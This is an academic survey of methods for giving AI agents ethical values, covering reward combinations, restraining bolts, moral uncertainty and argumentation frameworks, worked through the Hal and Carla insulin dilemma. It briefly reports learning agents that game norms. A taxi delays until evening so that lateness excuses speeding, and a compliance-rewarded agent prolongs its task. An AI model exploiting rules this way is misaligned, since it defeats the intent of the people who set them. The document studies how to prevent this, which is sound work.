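Later actions can change how good an earlier one is. Suppose Hal, once he has recovered, can order replacement insulin that reaches Carla in time in four cases out of five. The chance that she dies drops to 0.02, and taking her insulin and then ordering more has an expected loss of 7 instead of 15. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, point out that philosophers' proposals typically rank whole possible worlds, whereas a learning agent picks small actions with long-term effects, so someone has to decide whether a moral rule applies to the small action or to the plan it belongs to.

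### A cap on risk

Suppose Hal must also obey a rule that forbids any act with more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a death. Taking the insulin has a 10 per cent chance of killing Carla. The rule therefore forbids taking it, even though that option has the higher sum, and Hal dies without it.

This verdict depends on the word "causing". Hal's diabetes would kill him, so leaving the insulin doesn't cause a death in the rule's sense. If the rule also covered deaths that an agent allows, it would forbid both actions, and Hal would face a dilemma. Ecoffet and Lehman note that utilitarians often treat causing harm and failing to prevent it as equally wrong, while many deontological theories treat causing it as worse. A cap on risk builds in a position on this question, even though it looks like a technical safety setting.

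The result also depends on what the rule counts as one act. If Hal's plan to order a replacement is part of the act, the chance of causing a death is 2 per cent and the rule permits him to take the insulin. If the rule counts each repetition as a separate act, an act with a 4 per cent risk passes every time, but an agent that performs it 50 times, with independent risks, has an 87 per cent chance of causing at least one death. A cap on the total risk of the agent's policy would prevent this.

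Hal can use data to estimate how likely Carla is to die, but not to justify setting the limit at 5 per cent. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, build a method on this distinction. They derive a "test proposition" about a planned action from each ethical principle, and the action is ethical only if the proposition is true. Machine learning may help to establish whether it is true, but the principles have to come from ethical argument. They argue that otherwise a machine that learns from biased people will treat what people do as what they ought to do.

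### Four ways to combine values

A cap followed by a sum is one of four common ways to combine values. A *weighted sum* puts all values on one scale. *Strict priority* (lexicographic ordering) uses lower-ranked values only to break ties, as MARS does with its strata. *Constrained optimisation* maximises a sum over the options that break no rule, as in Sileno and Zurek's model. *Multi-objective learning* keeps a separate score for each value while the agent learns and makes the trade-off later.

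| Method | Hal's choice |
|---|---|
| **Weighted sum** | Take it (cost 15, against 100) |
| **Strict priority: fewest expected deaths, then property** | Take it (0.1 deaths, against 1) |
| **Strict priority: least chance of causing a death, then the rest** | Leave it (no chance, against 0.1) |
| **Constraint: at most a 5 per cent chance of causing a death** | Leave it (taking it breaks the rule) |
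| **Multi-objective learning** | Either, until someone sets the weights |

Life comes first in both strict-priority rows, but the rows give opposite answers because the modeller words that top value differently in each. The wording matters as much here as the choice of method.

Multi-objective learning leaves Hal with both options because neither is better on every value. Taking the insulin is better for his life, and leaving it is better for Carla's life and property. As Ecoffet and Lehman observe, such methods find the efficient trade-offs but don't determine which one to use. Many of them also search only for policies that are best under some set of weights, which can miss a compromise. Suppose one policy scores 1 and 0 on two values, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.4 on both. No weighted sum selects the third, because if the weights add up to 1, its total is always 0.4, while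 at least one of the other two totals 0.5 or more.

In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) combine multi-objective learning with strict priority. The designer ranks the values, and the agent learns to satisfy them in that order. Different rankings led to different ethical behaviour.

### Restraining bolts

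Norms can be added to a learning agent's reward function as penalties. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) borrowed the basic idea from the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. They gave a learning agent extra reward when its behaviour satisfied a formula of temporal logic, which has operators such as "eventually" and "until". In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) replaced these rewards with penalties for violations. An agent technically complies with a conditional norm whenever the condition is false, so an agent rewarded for compliance may prolong its task to collect more rewards.

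Temporal logic can't properly express that something ought to happen, but it can describe a breach. An agent breaks the norm O(α | β) if, at some point, β is true and α is false:

◇(β ∧ ¬α), where ◇ means "eventually".

Software turns this formula into an *automaton*, a simple machine that follows events and reaches a final state when the breach occurs. The agent then receives the penalty, and the automaton resets to detect further breaches. Because the agent's state includes the state of each automaton, the model can handle duties that have deadlines or depend on earlier events.

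The 2024 version required finding the right penalties by trial and error. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan compute them from a ranking of the norms. They treat each norm as a separate objective and rank the agent's own task last. An algorithm finds the policies that are best under some set of weights, and a second calculation finds the smallest penalties that make the policy respecting the ranking better than all the others. They prove that a policy respecting the ranking always exists and that an agent behaving optimally under these penalties will follow one.

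They tested the method on a simulated merchant who gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market across the map. The top norm was to reach the market before sunset, and the second was to stay out of areas with bandits. The way to the market led through one such area. The merchant went through it but avoided another, even though more resources lay that way. When its only norm was to avoid bandit areas, it circled near its home until time ran out.

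The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though the deadline was the more important norm. Its penalty was probably smaller because the merchant already earned rewards for selling goods at the market and needed little extra pressure to go there. The penalties measure what it takes to change one agent's behaviour in one environment, not how much each norm matters.

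A second test added the contrary-to-duty obligation to hand over the goods if bandits attack. When the simulation forced the merchant towards the market, it gave up its load in the first dangerous area and still avoided the second. A third test banned cutting wood, with a penalty of 88.1, but from step 15 allowed a merchant with no wood to cut some. The permission worked as a reward of 88.1 that cancelled the penalty. The merchant left the first tree alone, cut wood from the second after the permission began, and then obeyed the ban again. Standard deontic logic has trouble with both kinds of norm, but here a few penalties handle them. However, finding the penalties takes a lot of computation, about two and a half hours in the first test, which had only two norms and a small map.

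The proofs also concern the *discounted* number of violations. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, one violation now counts as 1, but two violations ten steps later count as only about 0.7 in total. A policy that commits two violations later can therefore look better than one that commits a single violation now.

### A learner with a conscience

For this reason, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) recommends not discounting violations in tasks that end. Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, also keeps violations separate from rewards instead of adding them together. Its judge, modelled on Jiminy Cricket, examines the result of each action. The judge uses arguments from stakeholders, such as a taxi company and the police, to decide whether an exception to a norm applies. If the agent has broken a norm and no exception applies, the judge returns −1.

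The agent learns to estimate each action's future violations and future reward. It keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward. In Alcaraz's example, a self-driving taxi's goal is to collect a customer in a city where the speed limit is 50 km/h and there is parking nearby.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
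| **Stop on the road** | 100 | 1 |
| **Drive at 30 km/h** | 40 | 0 |
| **Drive at 50 km/h** | 60 | 0 |
| **Drive at 70 km/h** | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives to the parking spot at 50 km/h. With a weighted sum, it would stop on the road unless the penalty for a violation exceeded 40.

Alcaraz trained such taxis on small grid maps for two million steps. On the first map, the taxi avoided violations and earned 77 points out of a possible 79. On the second, it earned the maximum of 140.5 without breaking any norm, but it did so by waiting until evening, when the rules treated it as late and lateness excused speeding. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*, meaning that the agent brings about an exception to use it.

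To prevent norm avoidance, Alcaraz has the agent track whether it was responsible for an exception. The agent's first priority is still to avoid violations, and its second is to avoid ignoring norms that it disabled itself. In one test case, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late, so it waits at a stop to pick up more passengers and then speeds. Under the most refined version of the method, the tram leaves on time. This version also lets the agent use an exception that arose while it was pursuing another legitimate goal, such as sharing energy with neighbours. It behaved correctly in all six test cases, while a policy that only maximised reward did so in one. The perfect score was to be expected, because Alcaraz designed the cases and judged them by the definition that the method implements.

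### Whether enough benefit can outweigh any wrong

Alcaraz keeps violations out of the sum because, if the possible reward has no upper limit, a large enough reward could outweigh any fixed penalty. The same problem arises between two moral values. With weights of 100 for a death and 5 for taking property, an agent would let someone die to prevent 21 thefts. Many people think no number of thefts could justify this.

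A defender of sums can reply that rewards in any given environment are limited, so a large enough penalty will outweigh them. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, cite a 1983 mathematical result to this effect. If a solution respects a ranking of objectives, then weights of 1, b, b² and so on, from the least important objective to the most important, will select it once b is large enough. The restraining bolts rely on the same result. But the guarantee doesn't carry over to a new environment, where a merchant who meets a bigger prize than any in training may decide that the prize outweighs the penalty.

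Another reply is to limit how much a minor value can contribute. If all thefts together can never count for more than 50, no number of them outweighs a certain death, but they can still outweigh a one in ten chance of a death, which counts for 10. This answers the objection about thefts without treating every tiny risk as decisive, though it means that thefts after the tenth add nothing.

Strict priority avoids both problems but has the serious flaw that even a small risk of violating the top norm can stop an agent from acting. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler describe a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip risks a collision and staying in the garage doesn't, so the car never leaves. Likewise, if Hal's top norm is never to risk causing a death, any chance that Carla has no spare stops him, as it did under the worst-case rule. Alcaraz's remedy is a tolerance margin.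 With a margin of 0.3, an agent chooses an action with 0.2 expected violations and a reward of 15 over one with no expected violations and a reward of 10. On one of the taxi maps, an agent with a margin of 1 cut across a strip of pavement, so it got more reward but committed one violation.

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler instead weaken the ranking by choosing a smaller b. They trained agents to play the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player earns points by eating food and, at times, ghosts. They tried many combinations of penalties and rated each resulting policy by

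rating = share of the maximum score + Σ b^rank(i) × share of possible violations of norm i avoided.

With no norms, agents trained with one common learning algorithm ate about 3.6 ghosts a game. A ban on eating ghosts reduced this to 0.005, and the average score fell from 1,498 to 839. The researchers then added a more important norm that required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before scoring 100 points. With b set at 10, the agents broke this norm in fewer than 4 per cent of games and ate about 1.03 ghosts a game, so they usually broke the ban only as often as they had to. Agents trained with a second algorithm broke the more important norm in about 40 per cent of games.

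In a version that allowed Pac-Man to eat one of the two ghosts, raising b towards strict priority brought small gains on the top norm and much larger losses on the lower one. This shows that the last small improvement on a top-ranked norm can require much larger losses elsewhere, though Pac-Man can't show how much risk to human life is acceptable. Most machines that operate under risk can't avoid letting lower norms sometimes outweigh higher ones, and by setting b the designer at least makes explicit how much of this to accept.

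### Uncertainty between ethical theories

Hal may also be unsure which ethical view is correct. Suppose he has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.7 in the view that counts costs as above. He gives the other 0.3 to a view on which taking the insulin is wrong and leaving it isn't. He could treat the two views like two possible states of the world and average over them, an approach known as *maximising expected choice-worthiness*. If W is the weight of the wrong in the second view, then

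cost of taking = 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × W = 10.5 + 0.3W

cost of leaving = 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70.

Hal should leave the insulin if W exceeds 59.5 ÷ 0.3, or about 198, which would make the wrong of taking it about twice as bad as a death is on the cost view. Otherwise he should take it. But neither view provides a way to compare the two. If the second view is absolute and W is infinite, he must leave the insulin even if his credence in that view is one in a million.

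Ecoffet and Lehman illustrate the difficulty by imagining one theory measured in "utils" and another in "micro-utils". Adding their scores gives the second far too much influence. Theories that share a scale can be averaged, but Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that utilitarianism and deontology share one. Following the philosopher William MacAskill, they average the theories that are comparable and combine the rest by voting. Under their principle of *proportional say*, each theory's influence should depend on the agent's credence in it, not on the size of its numbers.

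In one of their systems, *Nash voting*, every theory gets the same budget of votes to spend over a series of decisions, and the agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory. The theories compete like players in a game, so a theory may spend its whole budget on an action it only slightly prefers. A compromise that is no theory's favourite can't win. The other system, *variance voting*, prevents such tactics by computing the votes directly from each theory's scores. It subtracts the theory's average score from each score, then divides the result by the typical spread of the theory's scores across the decisions the agent faces.

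If Hal faces only this decision, each view's votes are +1 for the action it ranks higher and −1 for the other. After multiplying by the credences, taking the insulin wins by 0.7 to 0.3, whatever the value of W. But suppose he also faces an equally common decision in which the chance that Carla has no spare is 0.94. On the cost view, taking the insulin is better by 85 in the original case but by only 1 in the new one, so its votes for taking it are about 1.41 and 0.02. The other view's vote for leaving it is 1 in both cases. Multiplied by the credences, these votes lead Hal to take the insulin in the original case, by 0.99 to 0.3, and leave it in the new one, by 0.3 to 0.01.

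These answers are sensible because the new case matters little on the cost view. However, if the new case were the only decision Hal faced, he would take the insulin, by 0.7 to 0.3. What he ought to do about Carla's insulin then depends on what other decisions he faces, which is hard to defend. Voting also doesn't avoid comparing the theories. In the original case on its own, variance voting gives the same answer as setting W at 85. It uses a formula to set an exchange rate, and someone who thinks that rate is wrong has the same disagreement as before.

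Some uncertainty of this kind is still better than none, since Ecoffet and Lehman found that it can curb the extreme behaviour that comes from committing to a single theory. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, combine several principles because any one may give unintuitive results, though they add that the principles may then conflict.

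### What a reward stands for

All these methods assume that a reward can represent something moral. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) examines this assumption using metanormative theory, the study of ideas such as "right", "good" and "reason" that ethics shares with other fields. A reward comes in degrees, so it can represent how good an action is in some respect, or how strong a reason for it is, but it can't represent rightness, which doesn't come in degrees. In a learning agent, the right actions are those that belong to the best policy. An action with a negative reward can therefore be right if it leads to something better. For example, ordering a replacement for Carla may be right although it costs Hal money.

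They apply this to "Cake or Death", a problem that Abel and colleagues used in 2016 to argue that reinforcement learning suits ethical decisions. An agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them, but it can ask before acting. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is. If the wrong act earns nothing and the two possibilities are equally likely, asking first has an expected reward of 2, compared with 1.5 for killing and 0.5 for baking without asking. Abel and colleagues regard asking first as the sensible policy. Knoks and Slavkovik object that, by the model's own standard, killing is the morally best act in one of the two states. They add that whether a policy is moral has little to do with whether it maximises *expected* reward.

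The complaint about the strange moral theory is fair, but the second point is too strong because it equates "moral" with "objectively optimal". As the miners' case showed, an agent that lacks a crucial fact can have a duty to do what is subjectively optimal, such as asking before killing anyone.

A more damaging criticism they make of approaches with a fixed ranking of values, such as that of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, is that the right order can depend on the situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise may matter more than someone's welfare. Under strict priority, a designer can reverse the order only by giving the higher-ranked value a score of zero in those situations. Weighted sums are more flexible, because a small loss of welfare can count for less than a serious broken promise.

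Even so, Knoks and Slavkovik doubt that a single reward can replace reasons. Promises and harms are different kinds of reason, and an action usually has several reasons for and against it. A total of −15 for taking the insulin doesn't show that −10 comes from the danger to Carla and −5 from her property. Separate scores for each value would preserve this breakdown, so Hal could cite each reason when explaining himself to Carla.

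## Settling conflicts between values by argument

A model built from arguments keeps each reason separate, such as the danger to Carla and her claim on her property, instead of adding them together. It records which reasons count against which others, then works out which ones still stand.

### Attack and defence

Dung's framework records only which arguments attack which. A set of arguments is *admissible* if it contains no internal attacks and *defends* each of its members by attacking all of that member's attackers. A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. It is as much as someone can consistently maintain against every objection.

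Dunne and Bench-Capon reduce the dispute about Hal to four arguments:

- **A**: Hal should not take the insulin, because he may endanger Carla's life.
- **B**: Hal may take it, because he will otherwise die, while Carla faces only a potential threat.
- **C**: Hal must not take it, because it belongs to Carla.
- **D**: Hal must replace it after the emergency.

B attacks A because an actual threat to life overrides a potential one, and A does not attack B. C attacks B on the view that property rights are strict. D attacks C because Hal would still respect Carla's property if he replaced the insulin he took. B attacks D on Christie's view that Hal's need means he has no strict duty to replace the insulin.

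No argument can be accepted, so the only preferred extension is the empty set. C attacks B, and only D attacks C, so accepting B would require accepting D, which B attacks. C and D are ruled out in the same way. A is also ruled out, because B attacks it and only C attacks B.

Other disputes leave too many acceptable positions instead of none. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value-based Argumentation* discusses an 1805 New York case in which Post was hunting a fox with hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. One argument was that pursuit alone gives no right to an animal, a rule that keeps the law clear. Another was that a reasonable prospect of catching the animal is enough, a rule that protects a useful activity. The two arguments attack each other, so each belongs to a different preferred extension.

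### Adding an audience

With val(x) for the value that argument x promotes, the rule in Bench-Capon's value-based extension is:

x defeats y for an audience if and only if x attacks y and the audience does not rank val(y) above val(x).

The court in the fox case ranked clear law above useful activity, so Pierson won. In Hal's case, arguments A and B rest on the value of life, and C and D rest on the value of property.

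| Attack | Life ranked first | Property ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| **B on A** | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| **C on B** | Fails | Succeeds |
| **D on C** | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| **B on D** | Succeeds | Fails |
| **Arguments that survive** | B and C | B and D |

If life ranks above property, B defeats both A and D. No remaining argument defeats C, so Carla's claim stands, but Hal's need overrides it. If property ranks above life, D survives and defeats C, the only threat to B. Hal may take the insulin and must replace it.

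B therefore holds for every audience, which makes it *objectively acceptable* in Dunne and Bench-Capon's terms. C and D are *subjectively acceptable* because they hold for some audiences, and A is *indefensible*. "Objectively" means only that no ranking of these values removes the argument, and does not refer to the facts of the case.

An audience can rank property above life and still let Hal take the insulin, because B, C and D attack one another in a circle and only B rests on life. If life ranks higher, C's attack on B fails. If property ranks higher, B can't defeat D, so D defeats C and B survives. Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that in any such circle of three, the argument whose value differs from the other two always survives.

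If every circle of attacks involves at least two values, each audience's ranking also produces exactly one preferred extension. In each circle, an argument with the lowest-ranked value attacks one with a higher-ranked value, and that attack fails, which breaks the circle. Checking every possible audience can be very slow when there are many values, but Dunne and Bench-Capon note that real disputes usually involve only a few.

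Leila Amgoud and Claudette Cayrol's preference-based frameworks rank the arguments themselves. Dunne and Bench-Capon object that anyone can then rescue any argument by ranking it highest. Ranking values is more restrictive, because raising one argument also raises every other argument with the same value. If arguments A and B both promote life, for example, ranking life higher does not protect A from B's attack.

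Arguments about facts need separate treatment, because an audience shouldn't be able to dismiss a fact it dislikes. Atkinson and Bench-Capon give such arguments the value "truth", which every audience must rank first.

### A scheme for practical reasoning

To show where arguments and attacks come from, Atkinson and Bench-Capon use an *argumentation scheme*, a template for a kind of argument that holds unless someone raises a good objection. Their scheme for reasoning about action has five parts:

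In circumstances R, we should do A, to bring about circumstances S, which realise goal G, which promotes value V.

For Hal, R is that he has no insulin, A is taking Carla's, S is that he has insulin, G is that he stays alive, and V is his life. Seventeen *critical questions* go with the scheme, and a bad answer to any of them produces an attack. The main ones divide as follows:

| Questions about the facts | Questions about the values |
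|---|---|
| Are the circumstances as described? | Does the goal really promote the value? |
| Would the action have these consequences? | Is the value a legitimate one? |
| Would the consequences achieve the goal? | Does a side effect demote this value or another? |
| Could other agents change the outcome? | Does the action prevent another that would promote a different value? |

The remaining questions are whether the action, its consequences and the goal are possible, whether there are other ways to achieve the same things, and whether the action promotes further values. Some of these questions involve both facts and values. For example, whether taking the insulin leaves Carla without any is a matter of fact, but whether that counts against taking it depends on the values. People may also disagree about what promotes a value, and *States, goals and values* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2016)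 extends the scheme to record such differences.

In *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments About Action*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon divide practical reasoning into three stages, in which the agent represents the problem, resolves its uncertainty about its situation, and then chooses an action. They follow a similar order in an example about whether a government should install speed cameras to reduce road deaths. They first consider the factual questions of whether drivers would slow down and whether slower driving would save lives. If both answers are yes, an audience that ranks the budget first, followed by life, freedom and compliance with the law, installs cameras to save lives. An audience that ranks freedom first, followed by the budget, life and compliance, pays for driver education instead, because cameras intrude on privacy.

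If drivers would not slow down, the first audience still installs cameras, but now for the sake of the budget. Anyone who looked only at the decision would miss this change of reason, which matters a great deal to drivers who were told that the cameras would save lives.

### Thirteen arguments about Hal

Atkinson and Bench-Capon apply the scheme to Hal and Carla in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*. They describe each person by whether that person has insulin, has money and is alive, and then use the critical questions to derive thirteen arguments. The four values are the life and the freedom of each person, and running out of money reduces a person's freedom. As before, Carla survives if either of them can pay for more insulin.

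| Who has money | Hal should take the insulin if the audience ranks | Hal should compensate Carla if the audience ranks |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | his life above her life | (he cannot) |
| **Only Carla** | his life above her freedom | (he cannot) |
| **Only Hal** | his life above her freedom | her life above his freedom |
| **Both** | his life above her freedom | her freedom above his |

For Atkinson and Bench-Capon, the moral ranking puts life above freedom and treats the two people equally. A neutral observer with this ranking and all the facts would tell Hal to take the insulin unless neither person has money. The observer would require Hal to pay compensation only if he alone has money. If both have money, Hal may choose whether to pay.

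Hal doesn't know whether Carla has money. If he has money himself, taking her insulin and paying for it is morally acceptable whether or not she has any. If he has none, no choice is certain to be right. Carla will die if he takes the insulin and she has no money either, and he will die unnecessarily if he leaves it and she could have bought more. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call taking it "morally excusable" but not morally correct, because forbidding it would require Hal to put Carla's money above his own life if she has some.

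They also ask what the law should be. A law that permits people in Hal's position to take the insulin, and obliges them to pay if they can, leads to a desirable outcome in all four situations. It favours Carla when both have money, but it prevents a selfish Hal from letting her die when only he has money.

They consider an action justified if the same ranking supports it in every situation the agent can't rule out. Like the worst-case rule for the car and the cyclist, this test ignores probability. A penniless Hal is therefore excused rather than justified in taking the insulin if Carla might be penniless too, however unlikely that is.

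### Reasons that nobody can reasonably reject

Dung's framework leaves out the internal structure of arguments. *Structured* argumentation builds arguments from premises and rules, so an attack can target a particular part. ASPIC+, a widely used system of this kind, separates ordinary premises from axioms, which can't be challenged. Its rules may be strict or defeasible. An argument can *undermine* another by denying an ordinary premise, *rebut* it by supporting the opposite conclusion, or *undercut* it by showing that a rule doesn't apply.

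*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* uses ASPIC+ to model the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's contractualism. In this theory, an action is permissible if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would justify it. People may object only on their own behalf, and only with reasons that anyone in their position could give. In the model, each person weighs how strongly a fact bears on each value. If the weight is below the person's threshold for that value, the model removes the reason before any argument begins. In Bench-Capon's frameworks, by contrast, an audience's values affect which attacks succeed but not which arguments exist.

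In the main example, a household assistant knows that one person has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell a second person, perhaps the smoker's partner. All thresholds in the example are 2.

| | Smoker | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Privacy** | 3 | 1 |
| **Autonomy** | 2 | 2 |

The partner's weight of 1 for privacy is below the threshold, so the assistant discards that reason. The smoker's weight for autonomy meets the threshold but has no effect, because only the person receiving information can use the autonomy rule. One remaining argument is that the assistant should keep quiet because the smoker owns the information, isn't the one receiving it and finds it sensitive. The other is that the assistant should speak because the partner could make better-informed choices with the information. The first has a weight of 3 and the second a weight of 2, so the assistant keeps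 quiet. If the smoker had consented, an undercutting argument would have blocked the privacy rule, and the assistant would have told the partner.

The model compares single reasons and never adds them up. This avoids the problem with weighted sums, where enough thefts could outweigh a death. But one person's reason of weight 3 also defeats a hundred people's reasons of weight 2 each, and many people would find that hard to accept.

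The model reaches no decision when two opposing arguments have equal weight. Suppose Hal's life and Carla's each have a weight of 10 and her property has a weight of 1. If Carla has a spare dose, she can object only about her property, which his life outweighs, so Hal may take the insulin. If she has none, two arguments of weight 10 defeat each other. The model uses the *grounded extension*, which starts with the arguments that nothing defeats and adds only those that they defend, so it accepts neither. The recommended approach also treats facts as axioms, to keep moral reasoning separate from factual reasoning. Hal therefore can't use the model until someone settles whether Carla has a spare dose, which he can't do himself.

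People can also manipulate the weights, as the paper concedes. If the partner claimed a weight of 4 for autonomy, the assistant would reveal the secret. Even if people report their weights honestly, someone has to justify the assumption that one person's 3 means more than another person's 2.

### Weights on facts

Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, avoid giving weights to ethical principles. They treat principles as assumptions that an argument can attack, and put weights on facts instead. In their example, a care robot brings medication to a seriously ill patient who refuses it. The rules say:

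- If there is a risk and the robot acts beneficently, it gives the medication.
- If the patient refuses and the robot respects autonomy, it doesn't give the medication.
- Giving the medication despite a refusal contradicts respect for autonomy.
- Withholding the medication despite a risk contradicts beneficence.

The risk of harm has a weight of 7 out of 10, and the refusal has a weight of 9. An argument has the same weight as its weakest fact. Both attacks rely on both facts, so each has a weight of 7. The program finds two consistent positions: follow beneficence and give the medication, or follow autonomy and withhold it.

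The user can also set an *inconsistency budget*, which lets the program ignore attacks up to a certain weight. With a budget of 7, a third position appears. It keeps both principles but supports both giving and withholding the medication. Baldi and colleagues then compare the strengths of the two conclusions, 7 for giving and 9 for withholding. They read this as a slight recommendation to withhold the medication, and leave the final decision to a human.

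That recommendation depends on a value judgment, even though no principle has a weight. Comparing 9 with 7 assumes that a point of reluctance matters as much as a point of medical risk. A hospital that cared more about preventing harm would count a point of risk for more. The patient's reduced mental capacity also raises the risk in the example, but the refusal keeps its full weight of 9, although many doctors would give it less weight for that reason. Other systems learn the weights of reasons from experts' judgments about past cases, so their numbers at least have a source.

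### An advisor for several stakeholders

A household device affects its owners, its manufacturer has a reputation to protect, and the law applies to them all. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) proposes an advisor that represents each stakeholder by a set of norms and builds arguments from those norms. In the paper's example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana where it is illegal. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell both the parents and the police.

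The law supports calling the police. The parents' norms require telling them about it and, in that case, not telling the police. The manufacturer doesn't want to report its customers unless the law requires it. The teenager argues that smoking for medical purposes isn't illegal, but an observation that the smoking is recreational defeats this argument. Two preferred extensions remain, one for calling the police and one against.

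Each position now rests on several values, so the advisor needs a way to compare sets of values. *Preference-Based Argumentation: Arguments Supporting Multiple Values* also extends Bench-Capon's frameworks to arguments that promote more than one value. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre rank legality first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, service to customers and health. They try two rules, which give different results. With this ranking, one rule amounts to comparing the highest value on each side, so legality decides and the home calls the police. The other amounts to comparing the lowest value, which is health on both sides, so the result is a tie. Neither rule takes account of the values in between.

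Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, give the advisor three methods to try in order:

1. It checks whether the stakeholders' arguments already settle the matter between them.
2. It combines the stakeholders' norms, so that one stakeholder's knowledge can complete another's reasoning.
3. If both methods fail, it applies rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in the given context.

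The second method could help in the smart home. The manufacturer objects to reporting customers unless the law requires it, and the legal norms do require it. Combining the two removes the manufacturer's objection, though the parents' objection remains. This method can resolve a disagreement that came from missing information, without anyone changing their values. The third method resolves disagreements about values through precedence rules, so whoever writes those rules decides the outcome.

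Liao and colleagues acknowledge that stakeholders have to foresee sensitive situations and that ties can still occur. But their advisor, Jiminy, can explain a recommendation by giving the argument for the action, then answering each objection with the argument that defeats it. Alcaraz, whose learning taxis have a judge modelled on Jiminy, also expects argumentation to make an agent's decisions easier to explain to people.

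### Arguing about whole plans

The methods so far mostly judge single actions. In *Value-Based Practical Reasoning*, Luo, Liao and Gabbay use modal logic to find sequences of actions that reach a goal, and argument to choose among them. The formula Do(a)φ means that φ holds after action a, so Do(a)Do(b)φ means φ holds after a and then b. The agent checks such formulas in a model of its surroundings and records which values each plan promotes or demotes along the way. Each promoted value gives an argument for the plan, and each demoted value gives one against it.

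In one example, a robot has to reach a pharmacy to buy medicine. It ranks safety first, then keeping itself in good condition, then privacy.

| Plan | Arguments for | Arguments against |
|---|---|---|
| **Cut through the neighbour's garden** | None | Privacy |
| **Take the path and cross the road away from the crosswalk** | Privacy | Safety |
| **Take the path, use the crosswalk and step through water** | Privacy, safety | Good condition |

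Arguments for different plans attack each other, as do arguments for and against the same plan. An attack fails if the argument being attacked promotes a higher-ranked value. The argument from safety for the third plan defeats all its rivals, so the robot uses the crosswalk even though it gets wet.

Luo and colleagues prove that an argument with the top value always belongs to some preferred extension. The robot therefore follows the highest value at stake whenever that value clearly favours one plan, however small the gain in safety and however deep the water. A plan also has an argument in its favour only if it promotes some value. If the only route to the pharmacy neither promoted nor demoted anything, the robot would stay at home, even though the route reaches the goal. A modeller can fix this by making the goal itself a value. The model also assumes that each action always has the same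 result, so it can't represent a crossing that is probably safe.

### Who chooses the arguments

One objection to all these models is that the modeller decides the outcome by choosing the arguments. If the modeller leaves D out of Hal's four arguments, for example, an audience that puts property first accepts C, which defeats B, so A survives. Hal must then leave the insulin, and B no longer holds for every audience.

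Adding one attack causes an equally serious problem. Suppose A also attacks B, because someone thinks a possible death can count against a certain one. With life ranked first, there are now two preferred extensions, {B, C} and {A, D}, and the ranking gives no way to choose between them. With property first, there are also two, {B, D} and {A, D}. Dunne and Bench-Capon would reject this version, because they treat a circle of attacks within a single value as a flaw in the formulation. But this circle represents a real conflict between one life and another. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's version can represent that conflict because it treats Hal's life and Carla's as separate values.

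Defenders can reply that modellers don't have to invent the arguments one by one. Applying the critical questions to a description of the situation produced thirteen arguments about Hal instead of four, and Luo and colleagues derive theirs by checking formulas. This makes it harder to leave out an inconvenient argument, accidentally or deliberately. But the modeller still chooses the description. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's includes money but, for simplicity, leaves out the value of equality.

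A better reply is that other people can see what is missing and add it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe PARMENIDES, a program that presented a government policy to the public using the scheme and invited people to challenge it through the critical questions. Someone who opposed speed cameras could say whether they doubted the figures, the effect on drivers or the importance of the goal.

### Whether a ranking is too coarse

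A ranking of values cannot represent degrees in arguments either. B defeats A whatever the chance that Carla has no spare, because both arguments rest on life, whereas the expected-utility verdict changes at a chance of 95 in 100. An audience that puts life first would also let B override C even if Hal faced only a slight risk of death.

One remedy is to divide the values more finely, for example into certain and possible threats to life, and rank the parts separately. This works for a few cases but soon produces a long list of values that nobody can rank with confidence. The contractualist model's weights can express finer differences, but they need a common scale.

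Another remedy is to drop the single ranking. *From Contexts to Values* (2026) compares value-based frameworks with *context-dependent* ones, in which a function directly specifies which attacks succeed in each context and need not follow any ranking. *Choosing the Lens* (2026) gives an example of a result that no ranking of values can produce. Arguments a and b attack each other, both attack t, and d attacks b. Whatever values the arguments have, some preferred extension contains a or b, because a ranking can cancel only one of the two attacks between a and b. A framework that can treat some perspectives as irrelevant can accept only d and t.

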